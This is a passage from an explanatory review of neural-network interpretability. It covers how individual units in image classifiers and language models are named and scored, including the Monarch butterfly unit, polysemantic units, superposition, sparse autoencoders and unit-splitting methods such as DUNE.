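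Specificity is the share of images outside the category that stay below the threshold. A unit that responded at random would have an informedness of zero. For example, if 30% of the butterflies and 30% of all other images were above the threshold, its informedness would be 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.

The precision measure comes from a 2015 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who called a unit an object detector if people gave more than 75% of its top 60 images the same label. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's categories instead of people's labels, which makes the test stricter for broad concepts. If a unit's top images were divided equally among three breeds of dog, its precision would be 1 if people labelled them all "dog", but 0.33 under ImageNet's separate breed categories. The study therefore tests whether units detect the categories AlexNet was trained to recognize, and a good detector of dogs in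 general, or of wheels, could fail it.

The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 units, or two-thirds of those analysed, had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 unit whose precision for Monarch butterflies was 0.97. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did.

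Recall at perfect precision is a harsh measure when there are more than 700,000 other images. One mislabelled photograph, or one Monarch on a flower in a picture that ImageNet labels as the flower, could ruin a unit's score. Gale and colleagues therefore also calculated recall while allowing 5% of the images above the threshold to be wrong, and found a similar pattern.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found the same kind of disagreement about face units. They applied four criteria to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. A selectivity index above 0.3 classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while *d*′ and two statistical tests each classed at most 3%. When they measured whole channels instead, *d*′ selected the most, up to 35%. A count of a network's face units therefore means little without the measure and cutoff used. The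 choice of measure mattered less when channels were used as a group. A simple classifier trained to identify people from the activations of 96 channels had much the same accuracy whichever measure was used to choose them.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6 does well on some measures and badly on others. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, well above the 75% criterion. Its CCMAS is 0.92.

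The collection has 1,241 images of Monarchs, and Gale and colleagues found them across the unit's whole range of activation. Their mean activation is 39.2 and the highest is 95, but 72 of the images (5.8%) do not activate the unit at all. AlexNet classified those 72 correctly, so it can recognise a Monarch when this unit is inactive.

Despite the unit's high CCMAS, most of its total activation comes from images of other things. Solving (39.2 − *b*)/(39.2 + *b*) = 0.92 gives a mean activation of about 1.6 for images that aren't of Monarchs. There are 720,295 such images, so their activations add up to roughly 1.2 million. The Monarch activations add up to about 49,000, or 4% of the total.

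The top 60 images contain only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so the unit's recall is 0.05 despite its high precision. Even a perfect Monarch detector would have a recall of only 60/1,241 = 0.05 at this threshold, because only 60 images lie above it. Gale and colleagues present the low recall as a weakness of the unit, but it is a weakness of the measure, which leaves out the unit's responses to at least 95% of the category.

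Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also other images. The unit's activation is zero for 596,734 images, and the other 124,802 activate it to some degree. The table compares the two extremes.

| Images that count as detected | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All 124,802 with an activation above zero | 1,169 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

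This unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, at a threshold somewhere between these two. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold are false alarms (images of something other than a Monarch). They report the same for unit 3290, which also responds to Monarchs and has the highest informedness in the study, 0.91.

### How much the false alarms prove

The figure of over 99% must be slightly too high for both units. Informedness equals recall minus the share of other images above the threshold. If informedness is 0.91, that share can be at most 0.09, even with perfect recall. This allows at most 0.09 × 720,295 = 64,827 false detections alongside 1,241 Monarchs, so at most 98.1% of the detections are false.

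For unit 1199, recall cannot exceed 0.94 at any threshold above zero, because 72 Monarch images do not activate it. With an informedness of 0.82, the unit therefore detects at most about 12% of the other images, and at most 98.7% of its detections are false. The figure of over 99% is correct if every image that activates the unit counts as a detection, as the last row of the table shows.

These corrections are small. A more serious objection is that even a good classifier of something rare produces many false alarms. Only one image in 581 in this collection is a Monarch. A unit that responded to every Monarch and to 1% of the other images would produce 1,241 correct detections and 7,203 false alarms, so 85% of its detections would be false. In a collection with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, 99% of the same unit's detections would be correct. Unit 1199 would also look much better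 in such a collection, where about 85% of the images that activated it would be Monarchs.

The choice of threshold adds to the problem. Informedness is calculated from two rates, so one missed Monarch lowers it as much as 580 false alarms do. It is therefore highest at a low threshold, which nearly all the Monarchs exceed, but so do a huge number of other images. Someone who wanted to find Monarchs in this collection would choose a higher threshold.

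The share of false alarms at that threshold is thus weak evidence against the unit. An activation above zero raises the odds that an image shows a Monarch from 1 to 580 to about 1 to 106, a factor of 5.5. Four units that each gave independent evidence of that strength would together raise the odds to about 1.6 to 1. Real units overlap in what they respond to, so it would take more of them, but a population code could identify Monarchs this way without a Monarch detector.

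The criticism of the name "detector" is better supported. A threshold low enough to include the 72 Monarchs with zero activation would also include every other image. At perfect precision, the best unit in the study found only 8% of its category, and allowing 5% false alarms did not raise recall much. Gale and colleagues suggest that "detector" might be reasonable if correct detections outnumber both misses and false alarms at some threshold. For a Monarch unit, more than 620 Monarchs would have to be above the threshold. The other images above it would have to be fewer than the Monarchs, which means less than about 0.1% to 0.2% of all other images. None of the measures directly shows whether such a threshold exists, but recall with 5% false alarms comes closest, and it was low for every unit.

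Gale and colleagues conclude that unit 1199 responds to unidentified features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories. That description fits all the figures, whereas the name "Monarch butterfly detector" fits only the strongest activations.

Hidden units in some other networks separate their categories completely. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work in which Bowers and colleagues modelled human short-term memory with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some units in these networks responded more to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. These units appeared only when the network had to remember several words at once.

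A possible reason is that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network holds several items at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent item A, units 3 and 4 represent B, units 1 and 3 represent C, and units 2 and 4 represent D. Holding A and B activates all four units, and so does holding C and D, so the two pairs can't be told apart. Using a separate unit for each item avoids this. AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so the problem doesn't arise. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

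### Names that fail on other images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could name units from images made by activation maximization. For each unit, they generated 100 images with a method designed to make them realistic and varied, and showed them together as a panel. Five or six people looked at each panel, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

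| | conv5 | fc6 | Output units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| Units for which at least 80% of people saw a common object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those, units for which people agreed on the object | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Of those, units whose human name matched the category of the top-activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

The output units provide a check on the method because each has a known category. People saw a common object for only 59% of them, so the method misses many units that do have a category. People still saw one for far fewer units in the hidden layers, about 11 of the 256 conv5 channels and 63 of the fc6 units. The names they gave these units often disagreed with the evidence from photographs. For instance, people called one conv5 channel "dogs", and its top-activating photograph was a flat-coated retriever, but the category with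 the highest mean activation was "monitor".

People were instructed to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so these percentages do not measure how many units have some understandable meaning. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues let people write any phrase, they gave most channels in the same layer of another AlexNet a name that other people accepted.

Gale and colleagues tested whether newer networks did better by examining three channels that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". Each had the highest overlap score for buses in its network. ImageNet has three categories of bus, which made the responses easy to check.

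| Network and the images it learned from | Precision over the top 60 | CCMAS | Mean for buses | Mean for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.00 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, places | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, places | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three channels respond more to buses on average, so the response claim holds. But none reaches the 75% criterion, and none of the first channel's top 60 images belongs to a bus category. Part of the difference may come from how the images are labelled. Network Dissection compares regions within a picture, whereas ImageNet gives the whole photograph one label, so a bus in a picture labelled "traffic light" would count against the channel. This seems unlikely to explain all 60 images. Still, these are only three channels for a single category, chosen partly for convenience.

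More recent work has the same weakness. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applied the Wikipedia-based method of Dalal and colleagues to a different network and set of scenes. It confirmed the names of 32 of 64 units under the same 80% rule for new web images. But between 23% and 78% of the images for other names also activated those units.

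The "fence" unit responded to 98.75% of the fence images and 77.85% of the others, an informedness of 0.21. If one photograph in ten showed a fence, about 12% of the images that activated the unit would show one. The "dishwasher" unit had the highest informedness, 0.72, responding to 96.2% of the dishwasher images and 24.6% of the others. For 29 of the 32 units, responses were significantly stronger to the named thing than to other things. This supports the claim that these units respond to the things they are named after, but it isn't evidence that they respond only to those things.

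### Testing the measures

A useful measure should give the correct name a higher score than a name that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a unit that responds only to pets. Given six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active for the dogs and the cat. The table uses precision and recall as defined earlier.

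| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit fires on all images of pets and no others, precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because all the active images fit both names, and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU, the overlap score Network Dissection uses, is highest only for "pet".

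The paper turns this idea into two sanity checks. One randomly removes half of the list of images that fit the correct name, as if the name were too narrow. The other doubles the list by adding random images, as if the name were too broad. Each time, the score should fall by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if its score falls by that much for more than 90% of units in both checks, for real units in image and language models and for simulated ones that match their names perfectly. The table gives some of the results for real units.

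| Measure | Score falls when the name is too narrow | Score falls when the name is too broad | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% of units | 0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Informedness, rescaled | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
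| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 measures passed clearly. Two of these were cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines results from all thresholds.

Most failures come from rare concepts, as the false alarms for Monarchs did. Suppose a perfect Monarch unit responds to all 1,241 Monarchs and nothing else, but is given a name that fits only half of them. All the images that fit the name are still above the threshold, so recall stays at 1. The other Monarchs now count as false alarms, but there are only about 620 of them among more than 720,000 images, so informedness falls only from 1 to 0.999. The difference between the mean activations falls just as little, and the selectivity index, which uses the same difference, falls to 0.998. Informedness therefore penalizes missed images heavily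 but barely changes when a name is too narrow.

The researchers also tested the measures on units whose correct names are known, such as output units. Each measure scored every pair of a unit and a name, and a result of 1 meant that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one. Correlation did best, with 0.88. IoU and rescaled informedness both reached 0.81, while precision reached only 0.67. A measure that fails the sanity checks can thus still be fairly good at choosing among ordinary names. The weak result for precision matters more, because the common practice of asking people whether a name fits the top-activating images measures only precision.

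Some evaluations weaken a good measure by selecting inputs poorly. Work on language models often calculates correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random. With this sampling, correlation no longer passes the check for overly broad names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests that this is why Huang and colleagues found many false positives and misses in descriptions that had scored very well.

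Tests with generated images have the opposite bias. They compare generated pictures of the named thing with background images, which may include unlabelled examples of it. Researchers therefore tend to use measures that unlabelled examples hardly affect, but these measures are also poor at detecting when a name is too narrow. Bouanani and colleagues use two scores of this general kind and acknowledge that one of them, mean activation, does not test whether a unit also responds strongly to other things.

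IoU's success in these checks supports Network Dissection's way of comparing names, but it does not support the 0.04 cutoff or show that the best available name is a good one.

### How well current labels describe the whole range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, scored labels by the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named thing across a whole collection:

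*r* = mean of (*a* − *ā*)(*c* − *c̄*) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here *a* is the activation for an image, and *c* is 1 if the image shows the named thing and 0 if it doesn't. The bars mark means, and each σ is a standard deviation. A label scores 1 only if the activation has one fixed value whenever the thing is present and a lower fixed value whenever it is absent.

The measure penalises both misses and false alarms, as unit 1199 shows. If the unit counts as on only for its top 60 images, its correlation with "Monarch butterfly" is 0.22, because it misses most Monarchs. If it counts as on for any activation above zero, the correlation is 0.08, because it has many false alarms. Using the exact activations instead of an on/off cutoff would give a different figure.

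This kind of test is expensive because people have to judge images that activate the unit weakly or not at all, as well as those that activate it most. Labelling all 50,000 images for a single unit and name would cost about $600. To reduce the number of images, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to estimate which ones would affect the correlation most. They showed people more of those images and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection.

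They also had to allow for crowd workers giving the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images showed the named thing, one person judging them all would correctly mark about 38 and wrongly mark about 11,500. The researchers therefore combined several people's answers with an initial estimate of how likely the image was to show the thing. If that estimate is 5% and two of three people say "yes", a majority vote counts the thing as present, but the calculated probability is only 15%. If all three say "yes", it rises to 66%. In the main study, the initial estimate came from SigLIP. Together, the two techniques cut the cost to $2.16 for each unit and name.

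The study covered 100 units from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each of five methods named every unit, and three people judged each of 180 images per name. For the best method, the correlation between the presence of the named thing and the unit's activation averaged only about 0.2. The named thing's presence therefore accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in activation (the square of 0.2).

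Noise in people's answers may have lowered the scores, but an automated test with SigLIP gave only somewhat higher ones. The best single-concept labels reached 0.24 for the ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer. Network Dissection scored 0.12 and 0.03, and MILAN scored 0.09 and 0.02. Both were at some disadvantage because they were designed for maps of activation across an image, which the transformer units do not provide. Network Dissection's vocabulary also lacks many of the animal species that matter in ImageNet.

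Newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, and their quality varied more from unit to unit. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), suggests that these methods look only at strongly activating images and so produce names that are too specific for weaker activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* similarly argues that labels based on extreme activations are good approximations for many purposes but miss information at intermediate levels.

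The best-scoring method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), chooses names to fit the whole range of activations, which probably explains its lead. But the winning version and the evaluation both use SigLIP, which may have favoured that version.

The method can also describe a unit with a weighted list of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. In the 2025 version's automated test, a variant that used labelled images instead of SigLIP scored 0.18 on the ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. A single name therefore leaves out some of the unit's response to other things that people can name, but even the longer lists account for less than a tenth of the variation in activation.

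## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Single names predict activations poorly partly because many units respond strongly to unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Zoom In* and call such units polysemantic.

Activation maximization produces distinct images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, of furry legs and of shiny car fronts, which suggests that the unit is not driven by some subtle feature that cat faces and car fronts share. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an earlier example from a fully connected layer, where the procedure kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of the starting image.

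A unit can respond to different-looking pictures without being polysemantic. Another GoogLeNet unit responds to dog heads facing left or right. Earlier layers handle the two directions separately, and this unit combines them. The label "dog head" covers both, so it can still pass the exclusivity test, whereas an accurate label for the cat and car unit would have to be a list.

Polysemantic units also make the weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can study separately.

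### How two units can carry three features

Unit 41 (faces and clocks) and unit 42 (faces and dogs) from the earlier example show how a network could benefit from such units. The next layer can have one unit that combines them to find faces, one that subtracts unit 42's activation from unit 41's to find clocks, and one that does the reverse to find dogs, so two units carry three features. The table gives the results after ReLU, assuming that activations add up when a picture shows two things.

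| Picture | Unit 41 | Unit 42 | Clock result | Dog result | Face result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Face | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Face and clock | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Clock and dog | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last row shows an error. A clock and a dog together produce the same activations as a face, so the next layer detects a face and misses both the clock and the dog. How much this matters depends on how often clocks and dogs appear together. If they occur independently, they appear together in one picture in 10,000 when each is in one picture in 100, and in a quarter of pictures when each is in half.

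Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. With two units, that space is a plane, with clocks along one axis, dogs along the other, and faces halfway between. A layer with *n* units has at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, so it can represent only *n* features without any interference. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer with hundreds of units can represent far more features than it has units, with only slight interference between most of them.

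According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition works only if few of the features are present in any one input and the network can tolerate some interference. Rare features are therefore good candidates for superposition, while common or safety-critical ones may need their own directions with less interference.

Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition in GoogLeNet's weights. One layer has a unit that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the weights spread the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The network mixed cars and dogs even though it had already separated them. Olah and colleagues suggest that this mixing frees units for more important features. Later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

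*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in small artificial networks. One of them developed both polysemantic and single-feature units in the same layer, as real networks do. The theory also predicts that rarer features share units more often. This fits GoogLeNet, where the proportion of polysemantic units rises in later layers, whose features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges. According to the paper, its results about the geometry of features, and about how networks learn them, are less certain to apply to real networks.

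*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when a network has more units than features. A polysemantic unit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its layer has too few units.

### Whether single units are special

If features are directions, a single unit is one direction among infinitely many, and there may be no reason to study it rather than any other. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by comparing single units with random mixtures of units. They made each mixture by multiplying every activation in a layer by a random number and adding up the results. They then looked at the images with the highest totals, as one would for a single unit.

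In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those that most strongly activated one random mixture of units shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the top of each ranking. The later rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps explain why this was misleading. Random mixtures of AlexNet's channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the channels themselves. Yet for some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a mixture looked just as consistent as those for a single channel, and the single channel did better only on the overlap score for the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues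 also tried smaller rotations and found that the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased. Across ten repetitions, full rotations reduced the number in networks trained on places and in those trained on objects.

Training somewhat favours lining up features with individual units, probably because activation functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately. If clocks and dogs have separate units, ReLU can remove a weak clock signal without affecting the dog signal. If both units carry a mixture of the two, the cutoff affects both signals.

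*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) provides further evidence from image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Their units tended to settle on similar, though not identical, directions, which would be unlikely if the directions were arbitrary. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) questions whether the units' own directions are special.

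Even if units are better than random directions, other directions may be better still. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, grouped images by the pattern of activation they produced across 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50. They treated the centre of each group as a direction and scored it by how similar its top five images were. These directions scored higher than the units. A program also predicted responses to less extreme images better for these directions than for the units, so the advantage wasn't limited to the images that produced the strongest responses. The program's results matched human judgements only moderately well, and mainly in early layers, which is why the researchers used an early layer. They found largely the same pattern in three sets of recordings from visual areas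 of the brain.

### A network in which every unit carries identity, gender and viewpoint

The units in GoogLeNet respond strongly to a few unrelated things. *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which every unit in a layer carries some information about everything the researchers tested.

The researchers studied a network that had learned to identify people from 5.7 million images of 58,020 individuals. Its last layer before the output has 512 units, whose activations serve as a description of a face. The test set contained 22,248 images of 3,531 people, with wide variation in viewpoint and lighting. To test identification, the researchers measured the angle between the two images' activations for about 31 million pairs of images, with a smaller angle meaning a closer match.

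They scored the result by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of images of the same person matches more closely than a random pair of images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers then repeated the test with 50 random subsets of units of each size. The figure for 16 units comes from an earlier version of the study, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020).

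| Units used | AUC for identification |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

Sixteen units are only 3% of the layer, and it made little difference which ones the researchers drew. The units' activations were almost uncorrelated, with 95% of pairwise correlations between −0.17 and 0.17, so each unit provides a different clue to identity rather than repeating the same information. Parde and colleagues compare this to recognising a dog from either its tail or its snout.

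The researchers also measured how much of the variation in each unit's activation went with identity, gender and viewpoint.

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variation | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Highest share for any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Units with a statistically significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Performance with all 512 units | AUC of about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | Within 7.35 degrees |

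The test set has only about six images per person, so identity would appear to explain about 16% of the variation even in a unit with random activations. The average for identity, 69.1%, is far higher. Identity's share includes gender's, since a person's recorded gender is the same in every picture.

Gender and viewpoint barely affect any single unit, but both can be predicted quite accurately from the whole layer by combining many weak signals. Gender classification became steadily worse with fewer units, and viewpoint prediction was no better than chance with 32 units.

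The researchers used principal component analysis to see whether some units specialised. This method replaces the units' axes with new ones, each a mixture of all the units, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so components, gender mainly between about 150 and 200, and viewpoint mainly after 200. Each of the 512 units overlapped about equally with all three groups, whereas a "gender unit" would have overlapped mostly with the gender components. A second network with a different design gave the same results.

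Parde and colleagues then consider what a neurophysiologist would conclude from recording these units one at a time. Each unit would respond more to some people than to others, so it would look like a cell tuned to particular identities. But every unit helps to distinguish between all the people, and a low activation can be as informative as a high one. The neurophysiologist might also wrongly conclude that the network had discarded viewpoint. Viewpoint would seem to have almost no effect on each unit, but it can be predicted from the whole layer to within a few degrees.

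They infer that the response profiles of single cells could also be misleading in the brain's higher visual areas. They cite evidence that these areas in monkeys retain information about an object's pose and size as well as its category. They also note that the type of network they used ranks among the three most brain-like of 25 on one common measure. This evidence makes it plausible that the brain uses a mixed code, but doesn't establish that it does.

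The choice of layer also favours their conclusion. Rotating all the lists of activations together keeps the angles between them the same, so a rotated version of the layer would identify faces equally well. Comparing faces by these angles therefore gives no advantage to units that each carry a single attribute. The rotation experiments suggest that units are more likely to match single concepts in hidden layers where ReLU acts on each unit.

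### Giving a unit several descriptions

The simplest response to a polysemantic unit is to give it more than one label. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with several cooperating AI agents. One agent reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a broad description covering every plausible pattern. A second agent breaks the description into separate conditions, and a third groups those with similar meanings. For one unit, one group might cover words that express causes, and another might cover certain uses of prepositions. A fourth agent then revises each group's description over several rounds, using a score for how well it predicts the unit's activation. Scores mostly stopped improving after about five rounds.

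| Language model | Average number of meanings per unit | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model, and the score is a correlation between predicted and actual activations. Rewriting clearly improves the descriptions, but the number of meanings is less certain because it depends on how finely the agents divide the first description and how they group the pieces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also depend on the quality and variety of the strongly activating passages.

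A list of meanings is more accurate than a single name, but it doesn't identify which meaning is responsible for a particular activation. Monitoring the cat and car unit would not show whether the network had detected a cat or a car unless the two signals were separated.

### Replacing units with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way to separate the signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

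*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the activation of the corresponding feature. Training keeps the sum close to *x* while leaving most of the *f* values at zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has units, and researchers label the features instead of the units.

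For units 41 and 42, the dictionary could contain a clock direction (6, 0), a dog direction (0, 6) and a face direction (6, 6). A picture of a face gives the activations (6, 6). The autoencoder could represent these as one clock plus one dog or as one face, and training for sparsity favours the single face. This is usually correct, but it is wrong for a picture of a clock and a dog. That picture also gives (6, 6), so no method that uses only these activations can distinguish it from a picture of a face.

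The sum of the dictionary's features only approximates the original activations, so labelled features leave out part of what the network computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that a dictionary can split one feature into several, or let a specific feature take over some of the cases that belong to a more general one. The dictionary's features can then be polysemantic too. Using autoencoders to follow a model's development during training also takes a lot of extra computation.

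### Splitting units without changing the network

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, divide each polysemantic unit into subunits that add up exactly to the original. Their method assumes that different concepts reach a unit through different units in the previous layer. It works as follows:

1. It collects the image regions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each region, it calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying that unit's activation by its weight.
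3. It groups regions with similar patterns of contributions and creates one subunit per group.
4. It gives each incoming weight to the subunit or subunits for which that input matters most, and divides a weight equally among all the subunits if none clearly stands out.

Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars and has three inputs: whiskers with a weight of 2, headlights with a weight of 3, and edges with a weight of 1. The unit can be split into a cat subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a car subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. If a cat picture produces input activations of 2, 0 and 1, the original unit's sum is 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5. The cat subunit contributes 4.5 and the car subunit 0.5, so the rest of the network still receives 5, but a researcher can see that the cat inputs produced most of it.

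Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The dictionaries and sets of subunits were eight times the size of the original layer. The table gives some of the results. The coherence score measures how alike a unit's top-activating images are, and the description score how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across the whole collection. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the original activations remains and how accurately the model then classifies images.

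| Method | Coherence | Description score | Variation preserved | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

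The autoencoders show a trade-off between reproducing the activations accurately and having features that are easy to name. The JumpReLU version reproduces the activations almost perfectly, but its features are harder to name than the original units. The Archetypal and Matching Pursuit versions have features that are much easier to name, but they lose 10% to 15% of the variation and up to 3 percentage points of accuracy. A basic autoencoder can do badly at both.

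DUNE avoids this trade-off, but any division of the weights that adds up to the original would also score 100% for preserving the activations, even a meaningless one. Only the coherence and description scores are evidence for naming the subunits. In a separate comparison, three vision-language models judged the top images, and DUNE ranked second to a simpler method that preserved only 57% of the variation.

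Splitting units also leaves part of the problem unsolved. DUNE splits each unit separately, so if a network spreads "car" over ten dog units, the result may be ten car subunits instead of one. Most subunits are active to some degree for most images, and some activations are negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes each image with only a few active features. DUNE also finds its groups from top-activating regions, so a concept that activates the unit only moderately may not get a subunit.

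The subunits are still useful for some purposes. In a model that writes image captions, the researchers suppressed the subunits associated with an object, such as a cake. They could then remove the object from the caption while keeping more of the other content than they could with the original units or with sparse autoencoders.

### The case for single units

Polysemantic units are common, but many units may still respond mainly to one feature. Olah and colleagues describe polysemantic units as a major obstacle, yet after thousands of hours of study they concluded that most units, or sometimes other directions in activation space, are understandable. Some respond to unexpected features. For example, one family of GoogLeNet units responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In language models,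 how units represent features seems to vary by layer. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers mixed many features, while middle layers included dedicated units for high-level features.

Arora and colleagues challenge the assumption that single units respond to too many unrelated things to be useful, which has led much of the recent work on language models to use sparse autoencoders instead. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

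They ranked units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (preference with only the selected units − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

A score of 1 means that the selected units account for the whole preference. Together, about 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of units came close to that score. Replacing only those units removed nearly all of the preference. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

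Earlier studies had found single units much less efficient, partly because they examined a layer's output instead of its units' activations. A layer of this kind calculates the activations with a nonlinear rule, then mixes them to produce an output whose coordinates have no nonlinear rule of their own. Using the activations before mixing made the selected sets about 100 times smaller. This agrees with the explanation for AlexNet's channels, that single units are special where a nonlinear rule acts on each one separately. A more accurate way of estimating influence removed the remaining difference in efficiency.

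Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state before naming that state's capital. They found small sets of units that represented the step from city to state, and changing those units' activations changed the answer.

Two other papers support this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found small sets of units for arithmetic, including units that detect whether a number falls within a certain range. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer computes. It concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise", so some of the features that researchers extract with a second network were already available as single units.

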